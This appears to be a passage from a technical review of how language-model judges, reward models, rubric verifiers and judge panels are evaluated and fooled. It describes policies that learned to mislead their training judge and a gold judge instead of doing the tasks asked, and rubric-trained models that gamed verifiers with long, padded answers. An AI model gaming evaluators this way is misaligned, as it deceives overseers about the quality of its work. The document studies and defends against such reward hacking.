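Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used one gold judge both to label the training data and to score the finished policies. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning.

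The small judges then supplied the reward for training policies from three starting models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts throughout training but gave no rewards.

Judges that scored immediately led to ordinary overoptimization. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths the team tried.

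With the 4B and 8B judges that reasoned first, the training score again approached its ceiling, but this time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the scores alone, reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, which started from Llama and was trained against the 4B judge. It consistently wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score, instead of doing what the prompts asked. The gold judge's instructions already told it to treat manipulative responses as very poor, but it failed to detect the exploit even after the team added rules aimed at it.

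### The exploit misled a new judge

Liu and colleagues next tested the policy on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the chat benchmark that Yin and colleagues used. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had neither labeled data nor supplied rewards in the experiment. It also compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and the prompts came from a different source.

The eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing against a baseline of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the 28 published models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. These scores include the benchmark's adjustment for style, which did not stop the policy from misleading the judge and instead raised its score from 85.6%.

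The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. Hard prompts can still be exploited, however. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs, learned its own way to mislead the judge and scored 86.2% on hard prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. Policies that began as Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

This result weakens one of the checks that Yin and colleagues relied on, which was whether Chat-RM still came first under a new judge. Liu and colleagues' policy would have passed a similar check. Chat-RM probably didn't use such an extreme exploit, because it still solved most of the MATH500 problems, but a milder one could have raised its chat scores.

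### Why a rising gold score does not prove quality

A gold score can rise because the responses have improved or because the policy has become better at triggering the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues could see the problem in a growing gap between the proxy and gold scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same exploit worked on both judges, so both scores rose together, and testing on held-out prompts did not expose the exploit either.

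In a comparison between training methods, only one model may have learned such a strategy. Suppose an outcome-trained and a preference-trained model would each beat a baseline on 40% of prompts if they answered normally. But the preference-trained model uses an exploit on 30% of prompts, where its responses are worthless and the judge still prefers them 90% of the time. Its measured win rate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%, while its true rate is 0.7 × 40 = 28%. It therefore appears to lead the outcome-trained model by 15 points when it actually trails by 12.

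Reading a modest random sample of outputs takes little effort and helps catch exploits that a reader can recognize. If a policy uses an exploit in 3% of its outputs, a random sample of 100 will include at least one case about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues' policy used its exploit so consistently that a handful of outputs would have been enough. A sudden acceleration in the gold score, like the one they saw after 700 to 1,000 steps, is a good reason to read a sample.

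Strong judges agree with people on ordinary responses, but that agreement clearly did not extend to this policy's outputs. The evidence for this is the researchers' own reading of the outputs, as they did not measure how often the judge agreed with human raters.

In some settings, a judge can still agree with human annotators after a model has been trained against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to reward a model for factual answers and to evaluate it. After training, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95 of 100 answers, and the paper concludes that reward hacking did not cause the gains. This is good evidence for that task. The judge used the grading method from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and compared each answer with a reference. A judge that has a reference answer is harder to mislead than one deciding whether a story is good.

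A team can also test for learned exploits on problems with known answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has a model answer 100 such problems twice each after every ten training steps. The researchers sort its mistakes into families and count how often the judge accepts the wrong answers in each. They consider a family exploited when its share of all outputs is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. Subtracting the starting level separates errors that the judge always made from those that the model learned to trigger. Measuring an outcome-trained and a preference-trained model this way would show whether the judge's false positives rose more for one of them.

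### Judges that learned the gold judge's reasoning

The policies with high gold scores had all trained against judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning. To find out whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges without this imitation, rewarding them only for matching the gold judge's scores. In the table, agreement with the gold judge is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and about 0 means chance. The team measured it on 738 ordinary responses before training any policies.

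| Judge used in training | Reasons before scoring | Imitated the gold judge's reasoning | Agreement with gold judge | Policies achieved high gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No | No | 87.82 | No |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | No | No | 89.72 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | No | 85.10 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | No | 85.99 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | Yes | 85.94 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes | 89.34 | Yes |

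Imitating the gold judge's reasoning raised the 8B judge's agreement from 85.99 to 89.34, but higher agreement doesn't explain the different results. The 4B judge that imitated the reasoning had almost the same agreement as the 8B judge that did not, yet only the policies trained with the 4B judge achieved high gold scores. Policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, which used rubrics written by the gold judge, still overoptimized.

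All six judges had learned from the gold judge's scores. Exploits that worked on the first four did not keep working on the gold judge, so training on its scores was not enough to give a judge the same weaknesses. Judges that also imitated the gold judge's reasoning may have picked up its mistakes. If so, the same responses would tend to mislead both them and the gold judge.

Alternatively, imitating the reasoning may have made the small judges harder to fool, so that only exploits that work on many judges could succeed. Results with different reasoning lengths fit this explanation. An 8B judge that imitated reasoning averaging 43 tokens led to more severe overoptimization than one whose reasoning averaged 200 tokens, and judges that reasoned for about 980 tokens produced the highest gold scores.

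The exploit's transfer to GPT-4.1 also suggests that it works on many judges, but GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Scoring the same outputs with another company's judge would help separate the two explanations. Arena-Hard v2 offers Gemini 2.5 as an alternative judge, but the team used only GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

### Preference leakage

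A judge can also favor a model that it never rewarded during training. Many developers train models on responses written by a stronger model, and the trained model picks up the stronger model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated score a judge gives a model when the judge is related to the source of that model's training data. The judge and the source may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

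To measure the effect, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. It then trained separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three stronger models, or teachers, judged the resulting students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

On AlpacaEval 2, each judge favored its own Mistral student. GPT-4o preferred its student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time.

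The preference leakage score measures how much each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. GPT-4o's student averages 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, and Gemini's figure of 63.2% is 16.9% higher. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. Each excess is a percentage of the student's average, so the score doesn't mean that a judge added 18.4 points to its student's win rate.

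The next table gives average scores over both benchmarks for the Mistral students.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Source had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

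Leakage was not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as the judges, the leakage score was −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen students. The score depends on disagreement between the two judges, so a value near zero can mean that neither is biased or that both have the same preferences.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognize their own students, the judges' accuracy was mostly close to guessing or below it. However, a small classifier trained on the students' responses correctly identified, 82.4% of the time, which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the responses carried a recognizable style. Rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges apparently favored a familiar way of writing without identifying its source.

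The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' choices instead of their answers. This training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses labeled as better and worse, without a separate reward model.

That figure may underestimate the risk for a model trained by reinforcement learning. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, while Liu and colleagues' policies kept generating new responses and receiving scores for up to 1,200 steps, which gave them many more chances to find an exploit.

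Suppose a team trains two models on worked examples written by GPT-4o, then trains one further with an outcome reward and the other with a preference reward. A GPT-4o judge would probably overrate both, and much of the bias would cancel in the comparison. If GPT-4o also supplied the preference labels, only the preference-trained model would have learned from those labels, and the judge could favor it.

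### Reward models and judges that favor their own family

Reward models have a similar but weaker tendency. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) collected responses from eight models to 977 prompts and ranked them using reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Reward models built on the same base ranked responses from that base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than the other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and held for reward models trained on different preference data, so changing the data alone would not remove it.

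Developers nevertheless have a good reason to train with a related reward model. Malik and colleagues started with a Tülu policy that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks and trained it separately with each of 17 reward models. The better reward models built on Tülu and trained on similar prompts raised the average to about 60. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it to only 54.5 to 56.4, although they scored higher on RewardBench 2. A related reward model may therefore be the best choice for training but a poor one for evaluation.

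Recent frontier models still favor their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

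Every judge favored its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing different judges' ranks for the same answer matters because a good model may deserve to win. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the full panel also ranked it first overall, and its bias was only 0.97 places.

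Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias, which was present without names and fell by 0.09 places when they were shown. Removing the grading criteria left the bias almost unchanged, at 1.26. A more structured method may help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges assess several dimensions of a response.

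Judges also ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though this average includes each judge's own answers. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues can show that each judge ranks itself higher than the other judges do, but not which ranking is medically right.

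## A panel of judges from several companies

A model judge may favor its own answers or those of related models, so one remedy is to combine judges from competing companies. If one judge overrates a style and two others don't, the two can outvote it. But, as with ensembles of reward models, a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, and judges given the same flawed grading instructions will tend to make the same mistakes.

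*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel to evaluate models trained on rubrics. The panel caught many mistakes by the judge that had supplied the rewards, but its verdict on one trained model reversed when the training rubric was removed.

### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric reward grades a response against stated requirements, as an outcome check does, but relies on a fallible model's judgment, as a preference reward does. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model, here called the verifier, decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

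The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, with the same settings. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics as the verifiers but did not supply rewards for training.

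### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the verifier marks more criteria as met, partly because the answers improve and partly because the policy learns what the verifier wrongly accepts. The exploitation rate measures the second effect. Every 25 training steps, the researchers list the criteria that the verifier credits but did not credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

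Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria with weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2. All three panel members reject the first, two of them reject the third, and they all accept the others. Only unanimous rejections count, so the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%. If a majority were enough, the third criterion would count too and the rate would be 12/20, or 60%, so the unanimity rule gives a cautious estimate.

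In the table, agreement is the share of criteria on which the verifier and the panel's majority gave the same verdict for the untrained model's responses.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
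| Science | gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the whole panel rejected about two-thirds of the newly credited weight. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts peaked at 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The exploitation rate rose by a similar amount when the team repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

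The verifiers made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited responses with claims they didn't make, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger verifier left the policy fewer mistakes to exploit but didn't change what kinds they were.

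A panel could disagree with a verifier just because the panel is stricter. But constant strictness can't make one judge's score fall while another's rises, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and also graded it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger judge's own errors could still change as the policy changes. This seems to have happened in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, where the policy learned to mislead the gold judge too.

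To test the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which gives accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight even when one is more common. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Where it disagreed with the panel, the panel may have been wrong, and some of the 15% to 21% exploitation rate may not be exploitation. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5, which makes the panel's objections to its verdicts more credible.

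### A check against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, provided a check from outside the experiment. The team tested both medical policies on 1,000 of the conversations throughout training, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses using criteria written by physicians.

The untrained model scored 21.4 out of 100. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 29.3 at step 200 and then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. GPT-4.1 and both verifiers come from OpenAI, so a preference common to the company's models would not explain why one policy declined much more than the other.

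This is good evidence that the weak verifier's mistakes eventually harmed the policy. It is weaker evidence that the strong verifier's policy gave better answers overall, because HealthBench, like the training rubrics, scores answers by adding up criteria. A policy that has learned to cover many points can do well on both, even though physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and an automated process generated the training rubrics.

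### The same panel without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the training rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when asked about overall quality without the rubric. Each of the three judges favored the untrained model, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

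Without the rubric, the judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The training rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

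Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each requiring a particular fact. One answer gives four of the facts and nothing false. Another gives seven, along with five false statements that no criterion covers. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly scores the first answer 40% and the second 70%. Adding judges, or using more accurate ones, would not change the result.

The comparison without the rubric also had criteria. The researchers told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also asked for a separate rating of conciseness. These instructions penalize the faults the trained model had developed, so the untrained model might have won by a smaller majority if the researchers had asked a vaguer question about quality. No physician compared the two models' answers.

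The reversal was also much weaker when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, using the physicians' criteria as the rubric. Among prompts with a clear winner both with and without the criteria, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it had the criteria and the untrained model on 57% when it did not. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. HealthBench gives more weight (about 22%) to avoiding faults, which may partly explain the smaller reversal.

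### Shared criteria make judges less independent

A judge that applies the training criteria is not independent, even if it comes from another company and has never supplied a reward. It can correct the verifier's mistakes in applying the rubric, but it doesn't assess anything the rubric leaves out. In a comparison with an outcome-trained model, that omission would favor the model trained on the rubric. The same bias could arise with ordinary preference training if the judge's instructions repeated the guidelines given to human raters.

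*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of the criteria by keeping the judge fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which supplied no rewards, score it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. After training, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria written for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which cover whether the answer gets the key decision right for the user. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury its referral to a doctor in long text.

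In explaining the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames adding up points, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency with easy advice about drinking water. When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, the policy recovered about a third of the lost score. This is strong evidence that adding up points causes part of the decline, but omissions may cause some of the rest.

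Rubric training does not always make answers worse. Two judges without a rubric compared the trained and untrained models in four domains. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. In science they disagreed almost completely, and averaging their results would give 46%, which makes the two models look closely matched. A team that uses a panel should report each judge's result as well as the average.

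*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also found that rubric training helped. Two judges from different model families rated every rubric-trained version above its baseline, though by only about one point out of 100. The judges had a reference answer for each question but not the rubric.

Removing the rubric doesn't guarantee independence, because a new judge may reward the same shortcut. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a training judge. In one run, the judge gave Qwen3-4B extra reward for praising its own answers. The resulting model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, which uses another model as judge, it scored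 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the other model. That difference is small and may be noise, but the score clearly did not reflect the damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the planted preferences.

### Nine judges can be worth about two

Even without a common rubric, judges from different companies often make mistakes on the same items. The effective number of judges shows how much this reduces the value of a panel. Suppose each judge's error has variance V, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ (rho). The average of k judges' errors then has a variance of V × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With n independent judges, it would be V/n. Setting the two equal gives

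n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

A panel of k judges counts as k independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one judge if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges.

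The panel's majority was correct on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was correct on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with most annotators on them isn't necessarily mistaken, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and to 1.99 on RewardBench, where each item has a known better response.

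*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with other judges. Its main panel of ten judges consisted of five open models, each used with two different grading prompts. The next table shows that panel's effective number on RewardBench, along with Kohli's main result and two panels that include newer models.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
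|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models with two prompts each | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five open models | 0.19 | 3.83 |

Model family doesn't explain most of the shared errors. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was 0.389 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.603. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors. On RewardBench they shared slightly fewer, and on a second dataset they shared more, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 independent ones. Choosing one judge from each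 company can reduce the self-preference and preference leakage described earlier, but it doesn't make the judges' other errors independent.

A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be accurate. The three frontier models, whose effective number was 1.41, reached the right verdict by majority on 93% of comparisons, while the ten open judges did so on only 60% of the same set. The effective number measures how much the additional judges contribute, and when three very good judges miss the same few items, the second and third add little.

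Ignoring the correlation can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of responses, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one type of task, 28% of such samples showed a significant difference only when every vote was treated as independent. Treating each pair as a single observation avoids the problem.

The formula covers errors that vary from one item to the next, but not differential bias, where judges overrate one model more than the other. This bias can be a bigger problem. If three judges overrate the preference-trained model by 8, 10 and 12 points and score the outcome-trained model correctly, their average still overrates the preference-trained model by 10 points. The published correlations come from ordinary responses, and judges may share more errors on responses from a model that has learned to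 exploit a related judge.

### Where panels do better

Other studies are more favorable to panels. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) combined seven model families with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked product descriptions for an Amazon dataset. A typical task was to decide whether the text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The panel agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single judge outperformed it.

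That figure is partly circular, because the team accepted the synthetic data's original label whenever the panel agreed with it. This happened for 89% of products, and those labels were accepted without human review. Experts decided the remaining cases and rechecked a sample of 400 accepted ones. They overturned 3% of that sample, and none of the 100 cases on which all 21 judges had agreed. The panel was therefore quite accurate on this task, even allowing for the circularity.

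The judges' errors were still correlated at 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. A panel like this can still beat each of its members if they are similarly accurate, but it can lose to its best member if that member is much better than the rest. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Kohli adds that earlier work in favor of panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. A team with no known answers to check the judges against can't tell which one is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice.

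The two studies conflict on whether unanimous verdicts can be trusted. The experts overturned none of the 100 in the product sample, while Kohli found 9.1% of unanimous verdicts wrong. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. It is usually clear whether a description says a stand is silver, but people often disagree about what a sentence implies. Judging the overall quality of an essay or a medical answer seems closer to the second task, and even professionals often disagree about finished work, as the GDPval comparisons showed.

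Panel members match experts about as well as experts match one another, but that finding is about judging whether a response met a stated criterion, not whether it was a good response. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could therefore apply a rubric well and still pick the worse answer. The experts also labeled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against the study's rubrics.

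### Whether a cheap verifier is good enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict the findings about weak verifiers. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with up to 12 different verifiers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model from Google, scored an average of 1 point below those trained with the best verifier in each setting, and grading cost about 99% less than with the three frontier judges. Choosing the cheapest reasonably accurate verifier lowered scores by 2.7 points on average.

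A verifier's agreement with the frontier judges did not reliably predict how well it would train a model. The open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but on HealthBench the policy trained with gpt-oss-20b scored 37 and the one trained with Grok scored 46. Some verifiers harmed the policies they trained, and the smallest policy trained with LFM2 24B ended up writing answers about one token long. The study's title is therefore broader than its results, and the researchers say that verifiers are not interchangeable. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies scored.

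The length of training may explain much of the apparent conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues. On HealthBench, Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps of 120 prompts, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for about 475 steps of roughly 130 prompts. At step 100, the policy Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak verifier was only about 1 point behind the one trained with the strong verifier on HealthBench, but by step 450 it was about 4 points behind. A team that stopped at step 100 could reasonably have concluded that the weak verifier was good enough.

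The two studies don't conflict on how much harm a flawed rubric does, because Plesner and colleagues did not measure it. Their frontier judges graded every policy with the same kind of rubric used in training, and the researchers did not test for reward hacking or ask for a verdict without the rubric. The average answer on the legal and financial tasks grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The researchers say they can't tell whether the extra text was useful.

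Training is also unaffected by some errors that would distort a comparison. Both studies used the method described earlier, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so a verifier that scores all of a policy's answers to a prompt 10 points too high doesn't change the training update. If a judge scores only one of two models 10 points too high, the measured gap between them is wrong by 10 points.

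## Designing the comparison and correcting for the evaluator's errors

Every evaluator described so far makes some errors. A team comparing two models can exclude the evaluators whose errors are most likely to favor one model, then measure the errors of the rest. It has to make most of these choices before grading begins.

A hypothetical company wants an assistant to fix bugs in its customers' Python projects. It trains one base model on worked examples and then makes two versions of it. The outcome-trained version was rewarded for passing unit tests, and the preference-trained version for scoring well on a reward model. The company wants to know which is better.

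### Choices to make before grading

The company first states its target quality, the share of reported bugs that the assistant's first patch fixes without breaking documented behavior. It could also measure whether developers would merge the patch, but it has to say in advance which target decides the comparison.

Next, the company lists everything that contributed to either reward, which can be more than expected. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that requires no human preference labels, yet four models helped produce it. Qwen3-4B sorted the prompts by task, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote programs to check fixed requirements such as length, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B graded the responses. A GPT or Qwen judge would be related to that reward, and any judge that used the same rubrics would miss whatever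 they omit.

For the two coding assistants, the list might look like this.

| What touched the training | Which version | Evaluators to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests from 40 open-source projects | Outcome-trained | Tests from those projects, or by the same authors |
| A Qwen model that wrote extra tests | Outcome-trained | Tests and verdicts from Qwen models |
| Choices by 60 contract programmers | Preference-trained | Those programmers |
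| The programmers' written guidelines | Preference-trained | Any judge that follows the same guidelines |
| A reward model built on Llama | Preference-trained | Reward models and judges built on Llama, or trained on the same choices |
| Worked examples written by a GPT model | Both | GPT judges, as a precaution |

Benchmarks with ready-made answers need the same check. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 when measuring judges' errors because GPT-4o and Claude had supplied the correct answers in some categories, and some of the judges came from the same model families.

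After these exclusions, the company settles on two groups of evaluators. The first is experienced engineers who took no part in the training. They review patches with no time limit and write their own tests. Their verdict is the gold evaluation, but each review takes hours, so they can cover only 200 bugs. The second group is newly hired programmers, who have ten minutes per patch and review both assistants' patches for several thousand bugs.

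The company writes these choices down before it sees any results. If it tried five unrelated evaluators on equally good assistants, each evaluator might have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by accident. At least one of the five would then show a difference about 23% of the time. A team that uses a panel of judges should also fix its voting rule in advance. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on a small set of trusted examples. Their procedure chose a plain majority on each of eight outside datasets on factual accuracy, so a majority vote is a reasonable default.

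The rule for choosing a checkpoint matters for the same reason. Each version should save the same number of checkpoints, and the company should choose one checkpoint from each version using bugs that aren't in the final evaluation. If it instead ran ten equally good checkpoints of one version on the final evaluation's 1,000 bugs and kept the highest score, luck alone would raise that score by about 2.4 points on average. This estimate assumes that each checkpoint fixes half the bugs and that the errors in their scores are independent.

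Before grading, the company removes the messages that come with the patches, runs all the code through one automatic formatter, and shuffles the patches. Each reviewer gets the same number of patches from each assistant. After grading, the company asks reviewers to guess which assistant wrote each patch. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. A model judge that compares pairs should be given each pair in both orders.

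### Correcting an approval rate

The programmers' approval rate mixes correct and mistaken verdicts. They accept some share of the correct patches, called the true positive rate, and some share of the wrong ones, the false positive rate. So

approval = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

where the true rate is the share of patches that are correct. Solving for the true rate gives

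true rate = (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the evaluator must accept correct responses more often than wrong ones. If it accepted both equally often, the formula would divide by zero, and the approval rate would contain no information about quality.

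Suppose each assistant fixes 50% of the bugs, and the programmers accept 80% of the correct patches from either. Suppose they also accept 41% of the outcome-trained assistant's wrong patches and 65% of the preference-trained assistant's, about the rates that Wen and colleagues measured on their reading task before and after training. The programmers then approve 60.5% of the outcome-trained assistant's patches (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 41%) and 72.5% of the preference-trained assistant's (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 65%).

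| | Outcome-trained | Preference-trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Approval | 60.5% | 72.5% | 12.0 |
| Corrected with separate false positive rates (41% and 65%) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
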